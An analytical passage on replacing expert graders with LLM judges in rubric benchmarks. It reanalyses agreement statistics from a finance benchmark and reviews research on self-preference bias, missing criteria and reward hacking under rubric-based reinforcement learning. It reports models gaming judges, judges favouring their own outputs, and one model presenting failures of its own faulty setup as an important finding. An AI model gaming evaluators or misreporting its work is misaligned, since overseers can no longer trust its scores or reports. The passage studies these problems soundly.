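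*ICBCBench*, the other financial benchmark, found a similar pattern with its single judge. Agreement was 0.729 between the judge and the experts and 0.711 between the experts. That difference could easily be due to chance because the test used only 15 samples, so the larger test by Luan and colleagues is better evidence. Its published counts also allow several calculations that they don't report.

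### The items behind the 98.67%

The 98.67% figure covers only the 2,867 of 4,052 items (71%) on which the three LLM judges all agreed with each other and so did the three analysts. The excluded items are the ones most likely to cause problems.

Two mediocre panels could reach the same figure. Suppose six raters are each right on 84% of items and make their errors independently. A panel of three is then unanimous on 0.84³ + 0.16³ = 59.7% of items, and right on 0.593 ÷ 0.597 = 99.3% of those. When two such panels are both unanimous, they give the same label with probability

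0.993² + 0.007² = 98.6%

The 98.67% figure is thus compatible with raters who are each wrong on almost one item in six. The real raters were probably better, because both panels in the study were unanimous on 71% of items, while hypothetical panels with that error rate would both be unanimous on only 36%. The 98.67% figure adds little to this evidence.

The judges in the finance study rarely disagreed with the analysts when the analysts were unanimous, but LLM judges can disagree with people even when the people all agree. He and colleagues looked at code summaries that all three human raters had scored the same for how well the summary covered the code. Five newer judging systems reached an alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68 with those scores, though the raters used a five-point scale, which is harder to match than a yes/no label.

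Medical researchers face the same problem with tests that sometimes give no clear result. Gallo, Campanile and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, compared CT scans of 95 heart patients with an invasive test for narrowed arteries. The scans of 28 patients (29.5%) were too poor to interpret. Accuracy was 85% without those patients and 67% with them. The drop was large because the second figure counts every unreadable scan as positive, and only seven of the 28 patients had a seriously narrowed artery. The finance figure of 98.67% leaves out almost the same share of cases, 29.2%.

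*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, advises researchers to report unclear results separately rather than drop them, and to use a three-by-three table if the reference test can also be unclear. For the finance sample, the rows and columns would be "unanimous yes", "unanimous no" and "split". The table would show whether the 38 contradictions occurred mainly where the judges said "yes" or where they said "no". If the judges' unanimous "no" labels were the rarer kind but accounted for most of the contradictions, they would be less reliable than the judges' unanimous labels overall.

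The guide's conservative rule for calculating accuracy counts every unclear result as an error. Applying it to both panels gives 2,829 ÷ 4,052, or 69.8% agreement. The rule is too strict, because a split panel still has a majority label, which is often right.

There is also a statistical case for leaving unclear results out. In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) reanalysed 26 studies of heart CT scans. The scans' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 87.4% without the unreadable scans and 76.2% when each one counted as an error. Ma and colleagues' model, which treats unreadable scans as missing data, gave 87.5%. They argue that exclusion doesn't bias specificity if, among patients with the same true condition, whether a scan is readable is unrelated to what it would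 have shown.

That condition is plausible when a patient moves during a scan. It fails in the finance sample because raters split on items that are hard to label, and the panels' majorities disagree more often on those items.

### Agreement on the other 1,185 items

Agreement on 90.42% of 4,052 items means that the two majorities matched on 3,664. Subtracting the 2,829 matches on jointly unanimous items leaves 835 matches on the remaining 1,185:

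(3,664 − 2,829) ÷ (4,052 − 2,867) = 835 ÷ 1,185 = 70%

An evaluator who relied on the judges' majority for these items would therefore contradict the analysts' majority on three in ten. Whether this is a poor result depends on how often a second panel of analysts would have agreed with the first, but the study had only one panel.

The two extreme explanations of the physicians' splits in HealthBench also give a rough range for how often two panels of analysts would agree. If the analysts' splits are all independent mistakes, their error rate is 8.4%, and two panels would have the same majority label on about 96% of items. If the splits all come from toss-ups, 31% of items are toss-ups, and two panels would match on only about 85%. The judges' 90.4% lies between these values, so they could have been clearly worse than a second panel of analysts, or better.

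Evaluators can give disputed items less weight instead of dropping them. He et al. propose a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, which compares a judge with each person individually and gives more weight to items on which people agree. A score of 0 corresponds to random scoring and 1 to agreement between humans. In their data on how well commit messages explain a code change, the most disputed half of the messages received 17% of the weight. An equivalent score for the finance sample would use all 4,052 items but give little weight to those on which the analysts disagreed.

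### When the judges are unanimous and the analysts disagree

The consistency filter accepts a label when the judges are unanimous, regardless of how the analysts would have labeled the item. The relevant error rate is therefore the share of unanimous judge labels that the analysts' majority contradicts. Luan and colleagues don't report this share, but their counts limit its possible range.

The two majorities differed on 388 items (4,052 − 3,664). Both panels were unanimous on 38 of these. The other 350 are among the 1,185 items on which at least one panel split, but the counts don't show how many are among the 569 on which only the analysts split.

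- If none of the 350 are, the analysts' majority contradicted unanimous judges on 38 ÷ 3,436 = 1.1% of items.
- If all 350 are, it did so on 388 ÷ 3,436 = 11.3%.

If the 350 disagreements were spread evenly over the 1,185 items, 168 of them would fall among the 569, and the rate would be (38 + 168) ÷ 3,436, or 6.0%. That is only a guess, because disagreement is probably more common when both panels split. Premise 3 would be a good approximation for this benchmark if the rate were 1.1%, but at 11.3% the analysts' majority would reject about one in nine of the labels that pass the filter.

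At least one analyst disagreed with the unanimous judges on 569 + 38 = 607 items, or 17.7%. This sounds worse for the judges than it is, because the analysts often disagreed with each other on the same items. Two randomly chosen analysts would give the same label on

(2,867 + 569 ÷ 3) ÷ 3,436 = 89.0%

of the items on which the judges were unanimous. The judges' label would match that of a randomly chosen analyst on between 90.0% and 93.4%, depending on where the 350 disagreements fall. Even in the worst case, the judges matched an analyst slightly more often than a second analyst would have. Someone who would otherwise have hired one analyst therefore loses little by accepting the judges' unanimous labels. Someone who would have hired three and used their majority could lose more.

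Random slips can't explain most of the 38 direct contradictions, in which the two panels were unanimous on opposite labels. Constant error rates of 8.4% for each analyst and 5.4% for each judge would reproduce how often each panel was unanimous. But if those errors were independent, the panels would have contradicted each other only two or three times in 4,052 items. Most of the 38 probably come from something that one panel's members shared, such as their reading of a criterion.

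The judges are probably the ones in error, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different companies make the same errors on rubric criteria. The direction of the disagreements could help identify the cause. In Kohli's study of nine judges, 51% of the errors on items that every judge missed came from wrongly seeing a contradiction between two sentences, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. If the finance judges said "yes" on most of the 38 items, they may have accepted hints that the analysts rejected.

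But the analysts could also be wrong on some of the 38 items, since all three might have overlooked a figure deep in a long report, for example. Asking another analyst to review the items would take little time and would show whether the judges have a fault that could recur elsewhere in the benchmark.

### Two agreement figures that don't fit the counts

The reported agreement between analysts, 0.811, doesn't match the counts. Under the rule for three raters, 3,112 unanimous items and 940 split items give an average pairwise agreement of

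(3,112 + 940 ÷ 3) ÷ 4,052 = 0.845

Pairwise agreement of 0.811 would require the analysts to be unanimous on only about 2,903 items, 209 fewer than the table contains.

The judge–analyst figure of 0.848 is also too low. If it is the average percent agreement between one judge and one analyst, it should be between 0.854 and 0.873, given the published counts and the 90.42%. The exact value again depends on where the 350 disagreements fall.

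The analysts' figure can't be a chance-corrected statistic, because with these counts their alpha can't exceed 0.69, even if they used "yes" and "no" equally often. A macro F1 of 0.811 is possible if one answer made up about 71% of their labels. But with that mix, a judge–analyst macro F1 of 0.848 would need about 87.6% agreement, slightly more than the counts allow.

Missing labels or a third option such as "cannot assess" would lower pairwise agreement, because no two analysts would agree on some of the split items. The average would fall to 0.811 only if this happened on about 418 of the 940 split items. Those items would have no ordinary majority label, so the explanation is hard to reconcile with a majority agreement figure for the whole sample.

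Luan and colleagues may have averaged agreement by question or by type of criterion, which could lower both figures by giving small groups of items as much weight as large ones. There could also be a reporting error, since the 0.848 equals the share of items on which the judges were unanimous (3,436 ÷ 4,052), although this may be a coincidence. The item-level labels would show which explanation is correct, but the published figures don't.

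The discrepancy makes the judges' advantage look larger than it probably was. The judges lead the analysts by 3.7 percentage points in the reported figures, but by only 0.9 to 2.8 points when the lead is calculated from the counts. Even the lowest possible judge–analyst figure, 0.854, is above the analysts' 0.845, so the correction doesn't change the main finding about premise 1.

The counts also suggest how the judges would do on a formal replacement test. In the test from Omar and colleagues, the mixed panel would have one analyst–analyst pair and two judge–analyst pairs, so its average agreement would be at least

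(0.845 + 2 × 0.854) ÷ 3 = 0.851

The test would allow disagreement to rise by up to a tenth, but here disagreement would fall. An average judge would probably pass. Because the test uses alpha, this assumes that the judges didn't answer "yes" at a very different rate from the analysts. One judge could still fail even if the other two passed. The same labels could be used to run the alt-test from Calderon and colleagues, which would give each judge a separate result.

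### From single items to whole criteria

The analysts checked single items, but the consistency filter selects criteria, each on the basis of ten reports. No retained criterion had experts check it as a whole. A small error rate on single items can affect many criteria. If the analysts' majority contradicts a unanimous judge label with probability *c*, and the contradictions are independent, the share of retained criteria with no contradicted label is

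(1 − c)¹⁰

This is 89% if *c* is 1.1%, 60% if it is 5% and 30% if it is 11.3%.

Contradictions probably cluster, because judges who misread a criterion are likely to do so for several reports. In the Norvane Pigments example, the judges were unanimous on whether each of the four reports "compares the margin with a competitor's". Suppose the judges accept a comparison with any other chemical company, while analysts accept only another pigment maker. The two groups would still agree on Reports 1 and 3, which contain no comparison, but they could disagree on Reports 2 and 4. An analyst who checked only Report 1 would miss the problem.

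If the judges' errors clustered by criterion, more criteria would have no contradicted labels, but the affected criteria would be wrong for many reports. In the extreme case, the judges would be wrong on all ten reports for a few criteria and right everywhere else, and between 88.7% and 98.9% of the retained criteria would have no contradicted labels. The item-level results therefore fit both a benchmark with many small faults and one with a few criteria that the judges consistently misread.

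The distinguishability filter can also make errors more common among the criteria it keeps. If all ten reports meet a criterion and the judges label every report correctly, the filter drops the criterion. If the judges unanimously overlook the relevant passage in one report, the filter keeps the criterion and that report's tool loses a mark it had earned. With an independent error rate of 1.1% per report, this would happen to about one in ten criteria that every report meets. A unanimous mistake can also hide a real difference, causing the filter to drop a useful criterion. But only the first kind of mistake remains in the gold set and affects the tools' scores.

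Selection could also help the judges. They were unanimous on 84.8% of the sampled items, but only 25.5% of the criteria survived with all ten reports unanimous. If the sample resembles the full benchmark, surviving criteria supplied about 30% (25.5 ÷ 84.8) of its unanimous items, and the rest came from criteria that the consistency filter later removed. Labels for the surviving criteria may be more accurate, because a criterion on which the judges agree for all ten reports is probably clearer than one on which they sometimes split. However, the judges could also agree because all three consistently misread the criterion.

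Luan and colleagues could investigate this without new labels by repeating the comparison on only the sampled items whose criteria survived both filters. If the analysts' majority almost never contradicted the judges on those items, the case for the gold labels would be much stronger. Analysts would still need to label all ten reports for at least some of the retained criteria to check whether the judges read a criterion correctly in every report.

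## What is lost when experts leave the evaluation pipeline

A panel could label every retained criterion correctly and still produce a misleading score, because the criteria might be the wrong ones. Premise 4 is that the criteria left after filtering are worth including, and premise 5 is that experts contributed nothing else the evaluation needs. But an analyst who labels reports may also notice something that all the reports omit, doubt a figure that looks wrong, or object to a criterion that doesn't measure what matters. A pipeline without analysts needs another way to do these things.

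### Requirements that no report meets

The models that wrote FinResearchBench II's criteria based them on the ten tools' reports. If none of the reports on Norvane Pigments mentions one-off write-downs, a model that reads them is unlikely to write a criterion about write-downs. If it does, every tool fails that criterion and the distinguishability filter removes it.

Suppose an analyst has 20 requirements for a report on Norvane, and all ten tools fail the same five. A tool that meets ten of the 20 scores 50% on the analyst's rubric. If models write the rubric instead and omit only those five requirements, the tool scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. If the filter then drops four criteria that every tool meets, the score falls to 6 out of 11, or 55%. The two distortions partly cancel here, but they won't always.

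The tools keep the same ranking because they all miss the same five requirements, so an investor choosing between them loses little. A developer loses more, because the results would not show that the tool ignores write-downs.

Luan and colleagues report that the leading tool, Kimi, fails more than two fifths of the gold criteria, and conclude that it has substantial room to improve. But according to the judges, each gold criterion was met by at least one of the ten tools. A perfect score would therefore mean matching the best of the ten reports on every criterion, which might still not satisfy an analyst.

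### Criteria written by models and by people

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the source of the criteria matters. It used 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, on tasks that included general chat, coding, science and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each task from the instruction alone, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. LLM judges then chose the better answer with no criteria, with their own criteria, and with the human-written criteria. The table gives the share of choices that matched the human preference for five of the seven models.

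| Judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with the human-written criteria than with their own, so they were far better at applying a good rubric than at writing one.

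With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy stayed at about 57% no matter how many rubrics the model generated per task. Two human criteria chosen at random from each task's list raised it to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria directly with the human ones. Five methods of generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but that is too harsh, because some may be reasonable requirements that the annotators left out. The low recovery rate is more worrying for premise 5, because the models missed about half or more of what people considered essential.

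The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult examples, including pairs in which the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one or had more impressive formatting. This selection explains why some judges without criteria did worse than chance. The models in the study also wrote their criteria from the instruction alone, whereas those in FinResearchBench II could read ten reports. Reading reports may help a model find relevant topics, but not those that every report omits.

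Generated criteria did better for research plans. Goel and colleagues had models extract criteria from published papers, and machine-learning experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. The papers gave the models expert knowledge to work from, which a set of AI-written reports may not. The experts also rated only the criteria they were shown, so their ratings don't establish whether the lists were complete.

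### What unanimity selects for

Three judges are more likely to agree on whether a report states a profit margin than on whether its explanation of the margin is convincing. A filter that requires unanimity should therefore keep a larger share of the first kind of criterion. Consistent with this, when one FinResearchBench II judge was run repeatedly, its labels were least stable on insight criteria.

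Small differences in agreement grow when a criterion must pass the test on ten reports. Suppose the three judges agree on 90% of insight items and 93% of instruction-following items, and their disagreements are spread evenly. Then 35% of insight criteria survive (0.90¹⁰), compared with 48% of instruction-following criteria (0.93¹⁰). A rubric that began with equal numbers of each would end up with 42% insight criteria.

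No published study appears to have measured the actual shift. Luan and colleagues assigned their criteria to four types but don't report how many of each type survived, though they have the data to work it out. The shift could be smaller than in the example if judges disagree mainly on a few badly worded criteria. It could be larger if judges from different companies disagree with each other about insight more than a single judge disagrees with itself.

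Losing criteria that test insight would matter most where AI systems are weakest. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that when staff at the research group Epoch AI graded AI systems on the staff's own work, the systems did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks involving judgment. If a filter removes the criteria that test judgment, scores may rise because the test has become easier.

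### Figures the judges can't check

The published prompt for FinResearchBench II doesn't give a judge the company's accounts, market data or any other source for checking the report. Suppose the Norvane report puts the fall in net profit at 38%, when it was actually 28%. All three judges will still answer "yes" to "gives the size of the fall in net profit", because the report does give a figure. Their agreement doesn't show that the figure is correct.

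A judge might detect a false figure about a famous company if the correct one was in its training data, but last year's profit at a smaller company is much less likely to be there. Criteria written from the reports could make the problem worse. If a model copied the 38% into a criterion, the judges would fail the one report that gave the correct figure.

In one *RubricBench* case, a user asked what savings 120,000 would produce over 30 years, but gave no interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, while the other assumed 3% and calculated a total. The human criteria required an answer to identify the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written criteria checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge accepted the answer with the invented rate and rejected the one that asked for it.

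Replacing the LLM judges with analysts wouldn't automatically get the figures verified, because an analyst who reads only the report can't check them either. Analysts may be quicker to suspect an implausible number and look it up. But an LLM judge with access to the accounts could check every figure in 1,040 reports, which no analyst would have time to do. Who does the labelling matters less here than for the other losses, because verification depends mostly on what the pipeline gives them to read.

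### Judges that favour their own family

An LLM judge may score outputs from its own model family too generously. A raw difference in scores doesn't prove this, because those outputs may really be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues looked only at cases in which the judge's own output was objectively worse, and found that judges still tended to favour it.

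Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended this approach to yes/no criteria, in what they describe as the first study of its kind. They used two benchmarks on which a program can determine the correct label. IFEval tests simple instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench tests whether code works. For each of 12 judges, they calculated:

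self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The ratios were often larger on LiveCodeBench, at about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-5 was right on 97% of all labels and passed at most about 5% of other models' failures, since a judge can't pass more than 100% of its own. Still, the bias is hard to attribute to ambiguous criteria or task difficulty, because the criteria left no room for interpretation and the ratio stayed high at most levels of difficulty.

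On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority label of five LLMs from different families. Six of the 12 judges were significantly more lenient towards their own outputs, four were significantly stricter and two showed no clear difference. After an adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own outputs 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own almost 11. The reference labels came from LLMs rather than physicians, so these figures measure how far a judge departs from other LLMs. Every family also had a vote in the reference, which probably makes the bias look smaller than it is.

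Judges showed more self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and on criteria with negative points, than on criteria about accuracy. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias on IFEval but did not remove it. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced the bias. This is an advantage of agreement-based filters, but it has to be weighed against the insight criteria they may remove.

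A rubric alone doesn't seem to do much to stop LLM judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLM judges ranked anonymous answers to medical questions. On average, they placed their own answers 1.22 positions too high with five criteria to follow and 1.26 positions too high with none. The task was ranking, so the result may not carry over to separate yes/no labels.

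### When rubric scores become training rewards

A developer can use a rubric to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Luan and colleagues suggest that their pipeline could support "evaluation-driven system improvement". If LLM judges provide the scores, the model learns to produce whatever the judges accept. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the risk with a simple equation:

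judge's score = true quality + judge's bias + random noise

Training can raise the score by increasing either true quality or the bias term. Reward hacking occurs when the bias term grows while true quality stays the same or falls.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-oss-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the answers but took no part in the training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked "met" and calculated how many all three panel members rejected.

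With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-oss-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini's labels had matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical items, and it had wrongly labeled only about 10% of items "met". That check would not have predicted the rise, because training changed the answers and concentrated them where the judge made mistakes.

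In about a third of the wrongly credited criteria, the judge treated something the answer had only implied, or had left out, as if the answer had stated it. Reading the Norvane report's remark about import duties as a clear statement of risk is the same mistake. Training with such a judge would reward a model for writing more hints of this kind.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After a model received medical training with GPT-oss-120B as the judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but when they compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

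The content of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check its truth or penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Physicians writing for HealthBench had the same difficulty to a lesser degree, with 76.1% of the weight on the first type and 22.5% on the second.

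*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in medical consultations. Training raised the coverage of relevant points by five points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28, to less than half its starting level. This loss appeared only on criteria kept out of training. Without a rubric, one LLM judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and a judge from another family preferred it in nearly all of them. A judge from the same family as the training judge detected a smaller loss, so developers who check results with a related model may underestimate the harm.

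LLM judges, not human experts, measured the declines in both experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a partial defence of this method. If a reference judge is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount, its bias shifts the whole curve of scores over time but can't make the curve fall while the training judge's scores rise. The defence fails if the bias depends on something that training changes. Answers in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues became much longer, so a panel that disliked long answers would also have given them lower marks, and physicians might have disliked the length more or less than such a panel.

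Goel and colleagues ran the clearest experiment in which rubric scores and experts' judgments both improved. Their experts usually preferred the trained model's research plans. Several precautions probably helped. The researchers limited each plan to 750 words so the model couldn't earn credit by writing more. They also checked progress with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, that wasn't used in training. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising but Claude's did not, so they used the model from step 100. No expert compared the later versions, so it isn't known whether experts would have noticed the decline.

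Even at step 100, the experts found weaknesses that the training score did not reflect. They favoured the trained model's plan for soundness in 72.5% of comparisons, but for feasibility in only 36.4% and for clarity of execution in 43.7%. The training judge rated the plans as becoming more efficient, while Claude rated them as becoming less efficient. A second LLM can therefore catch some of these problems, but human experts were needed to establish that the plans were better overall.

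### When the judge or the systems change

An expert check of an LLM judge covers one model with one prompt on one set of outputs, and all three can change. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had newer leading models than the judges that Luan and colleagues compared with financial analysts. When a company withdraws an old model, an evaluator has to choose a replacement, even if analysts have not tested it.

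Different models can give very different labels with the same prompt. In the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, agreement with the reference panel on medical items ranged from 92.6% for GPT-5 to 61.9% for the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrongly marked 37% of all items "met". Few evaluators would substitute the small model for GPT-5, but the range shows that a validated prompt doesn't make every judge reliable.

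Replacing an LLM judge, even with a more accurate one, makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones. Suppose a research tool meets 60% of its criteria. The old judge correctly labels 95% of the criteria that the tool meets and 80% of those it misses, so it gives the tool 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 20% = 65%. The new judge correctly labels 90% and 95% respectively, so it gives 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 5% = 56%. The tool appears nine points worse although its reports are identical. An evaluator can avoid this mistake at little expense by regrading the old reports with the new judge, but only a comparison with experts can show that the new judge is more accurate.

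Human graders also change. Analysts leave, and their replacements may apply different standards, but an evaluator can ask the replacements to discuss disputed items with their predecessors. LLM judges can exchange reasons too, but those reasons don't reveal what the person who commissioned the rubric wanted from it.

### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Automated scores can also hide differences that people see when they examine finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported on six models that had attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

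The index combines results from many benchmarks, including mathematics and software engineering, into one number. It is not a judge panel, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure how LLM judges differ from experts, and part of the gap may arise because the tasks are different. An overall index can also hide differences between its parts. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering.

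The index and the hand grades sometimes agree. Those two earlier models were close on the index, and both averaged 65% when Epoch graded them in October. But the November result shows that two models can nearly tie on a broad automated measure and still differ on a particular kind of work.

The graders also found faults that are easy to miss in a fluent report. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A judge that checked only whether the report "states a key finding" would have answered "yes". Someone who knew how such an experiment should work could see that the finding came from a mistake in the setup.

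Epoch's staff also used a rubric, so their experience mainly supports keeping people involved in deciding what the criteria and scores mean, rather than abandoning rubrics. Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. They also removed a basic chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, because they had begun to automate that step in their daily work. The distinguishability filter could have dropped the same task only if every other system had also passed it.

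### The case for removing experts anyway

Experts miss details, disagree with each other and sometimes change their minds, while an evaluator can rerun an LLM judge on the same items as often as needed. Human-written rubrics can have gaps too. In *RubricBench*, two annotators wrote separate lists of criteria for each task, and the senior reviewer kept only those on which there was consensus. This step could have removed a requirement that only one careful annotator thought of, much as an automatic filter would.

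Experts are also too slow for much of the work. The study of research plans needed 225 hours of expert time to compare two models on 100 goals, so Goel and colleagues could run the comparison only once, after they had finished developing the model. Most evaluators who rely on experts will therefore have to settle for a small sample.

A large sample with imperfect labels can be more informative than a small one with perfect labels. Suppose one research tool meets 65% of criteria and another meets 60%. Experts who make no mistakes label 200 items for each tool and find a gap of five points, but the 95% margin of error is about 9.5 points, so they can't tell which tool is better. A judge that is right 90% of the time, whether or not a criterion is met, grades 2,600 items for each tool. It finds a smaller gap of four points, but the margin of error is only 2.7 points, so its results are enough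 to identify the better tool.

This advantage depends on the judge treating both tools alike. If it favoured the weaker tool by four points, slightly less than GPT-5 favoured itself on HealthBench, the measured gap would be zero. Labelling ten times as many items would then only make the false tie look more certain, and it would not reveal a requirement missing from the rubric or a false figure that every judge accepts.

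## Using a small expert sample to check and correct LLM judges

An evaluator can combine a few hundred expert labels with several thousand from LLM judges. The expert labels can be used to measure how often the judges are wrong, correct their scores and find gaps in the rubric. How well this works depends mainly on which items the experts label.

### Auditing unanimous labels

Unanimous labels are the ones an evaluator is most likely to accept without checking. To audit them, the evaluator draws unanimous items at random, asks experts to label them without seeing the judges' answers, and counts the contradictions. If experts find none in *n* items, the highest error rate *R* that fits this result at 95% confidence satisfies

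(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05

*R* is just under 1% for 300 items and just under 2% for 150. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses the general form of this bound, which also covers samples that contain errors. With three errors in 300 items, the observed error rate is 1% and the bound is about 2.6%.

An audit may well find some contradictions, so the evaluator should decide in advance what error rate is acceptable. In the finance test by Luan and colleagues, the analysts' majority contradicted between 1.1% and 11.3% of the judges' unanimous labels. Even at 1.1%, an audit of 300 items would have only about a 4% chance of finding no contradictions.

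At 30 seconds per item, one expert can label 300 items in two and a half hours, or longer if each item requires reading a long report. One expert isn't really enough, because a single finance analyst would have contradicted the unanimous judges on roughly 20 to 30 of 300 items, often because that analyst disagreed with the other two analysts. Having two more analysts label only the contradicted items would settle most of these cases with little extra work. But this misses any error that the first analyst shares with the judges, so a strict bound requires three analysts to label every item.

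The audit may also include too few items with the rarer label. If the judges unanimously label only 30 of the 300 items "not met", finding no errors among those 30 shows only that the error rate for that label is below about 9.5%. An evaluator who wants to use the judges' labels to find faults should draw a separate sample of "not met" items.

### Why checking only split items isn't enough

Sending experts only the items on which the judges split finds the most errors per hour, but it leaves every unanimous error in place. The earlier panel of three judges, whose errors have a correlation of 0.39, would split on 29% of items. Even if experts corrected every error in those items, 6.7% of all labels would still be wrong.

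The experts' labels wouldn't reveal the remaining errors either. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what checked labels establish when nothing is known about the unchecked ones. In this example, experts would find the majority right on 63% of the split items. The majority's accuracy over all items could then be anywhere from 18%, if every unanimous label were wrong, to 89%, if every one were right.

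The solution is to draw some items at random from both groups and weight the results by the size of each group. Choi and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. That confidence was often far too high, but this didn't bias the estimates, because the confidence only determined the groups. With 200 checked answers, a simple random sample would have estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy with a typical error of about 2.8 points. Grouping reduced the error to 2.5 points when each group's share of the checks matched its size, but raised it to 4.6 points when every group received the same number of checks.

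### Correcting a pass rate

An evaluator who only needs a tool's overall pass rate doesn't have to correct individual labels. It is enough to know the judge's hit rate on "met" items, known as its sensitivity, and its hit rate on "not met" items, known as its specificity. The judge's "met" labels include both correct ones and mistakes, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

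Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge marks 55% of a research tool's items "met", and experts have found that the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity 0.85. The corrected rate is (0.55 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 50%. If 50 of 100 items are really met, the judge correctly marks 47.5 of them "met" and wrongly marks 7.5 of the others "met", for a total of 55. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out when a tool meets exactly 75% of its items, so the judge overstates the rate for any tool that meets less than 75% and understates it for any tool that meets more.

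The corrected rate is only as precise as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If experts label 100 "met" and 100 "not met" items to estimate them, the 95% margin of error is about 5.1 points, however many items the judge labels. With 5,000 judge labels, the uncorrected 55% would have a margin of only 1.4 points, but its interval would exclude the true rate of 50%.

With 200 expert labels and no judge, the margin would be 6.9 points, so the judge helps here, but it doesn't always. A judge that is equally accurate on both labels has to be right more than 85% of the time to improve on the experts' labels alone, even when half the items are "met", and about 93% of the time when 90% are "met". Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's choices between chatbot answers, and none reached the required accuracy, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

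Choi and colleagues found that the correction reduced the number of expert labels needed for only six of 56 combinations of judge and evaluated model on their text questions, and for none on questions with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but correcting its scores would have taken four times as many expert labels as estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy directly. Their calculation also leaves out the labelling needed to find enough items with the rarer label, since an evaluator can't identify those items until an expert has labelled them.

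### When the correction points the wrong way

A judge's error rates can differ between tools, so rates estimated on one tool may not hold for another. Suppose experts measure the rates above on Tool A's reports. Tool B's reports contain many vague hints that the judge accepts, so the judge's specificity for Tool B is only 0.65.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
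| Judge's uncorrected score | 59% | 65% | −6 points |
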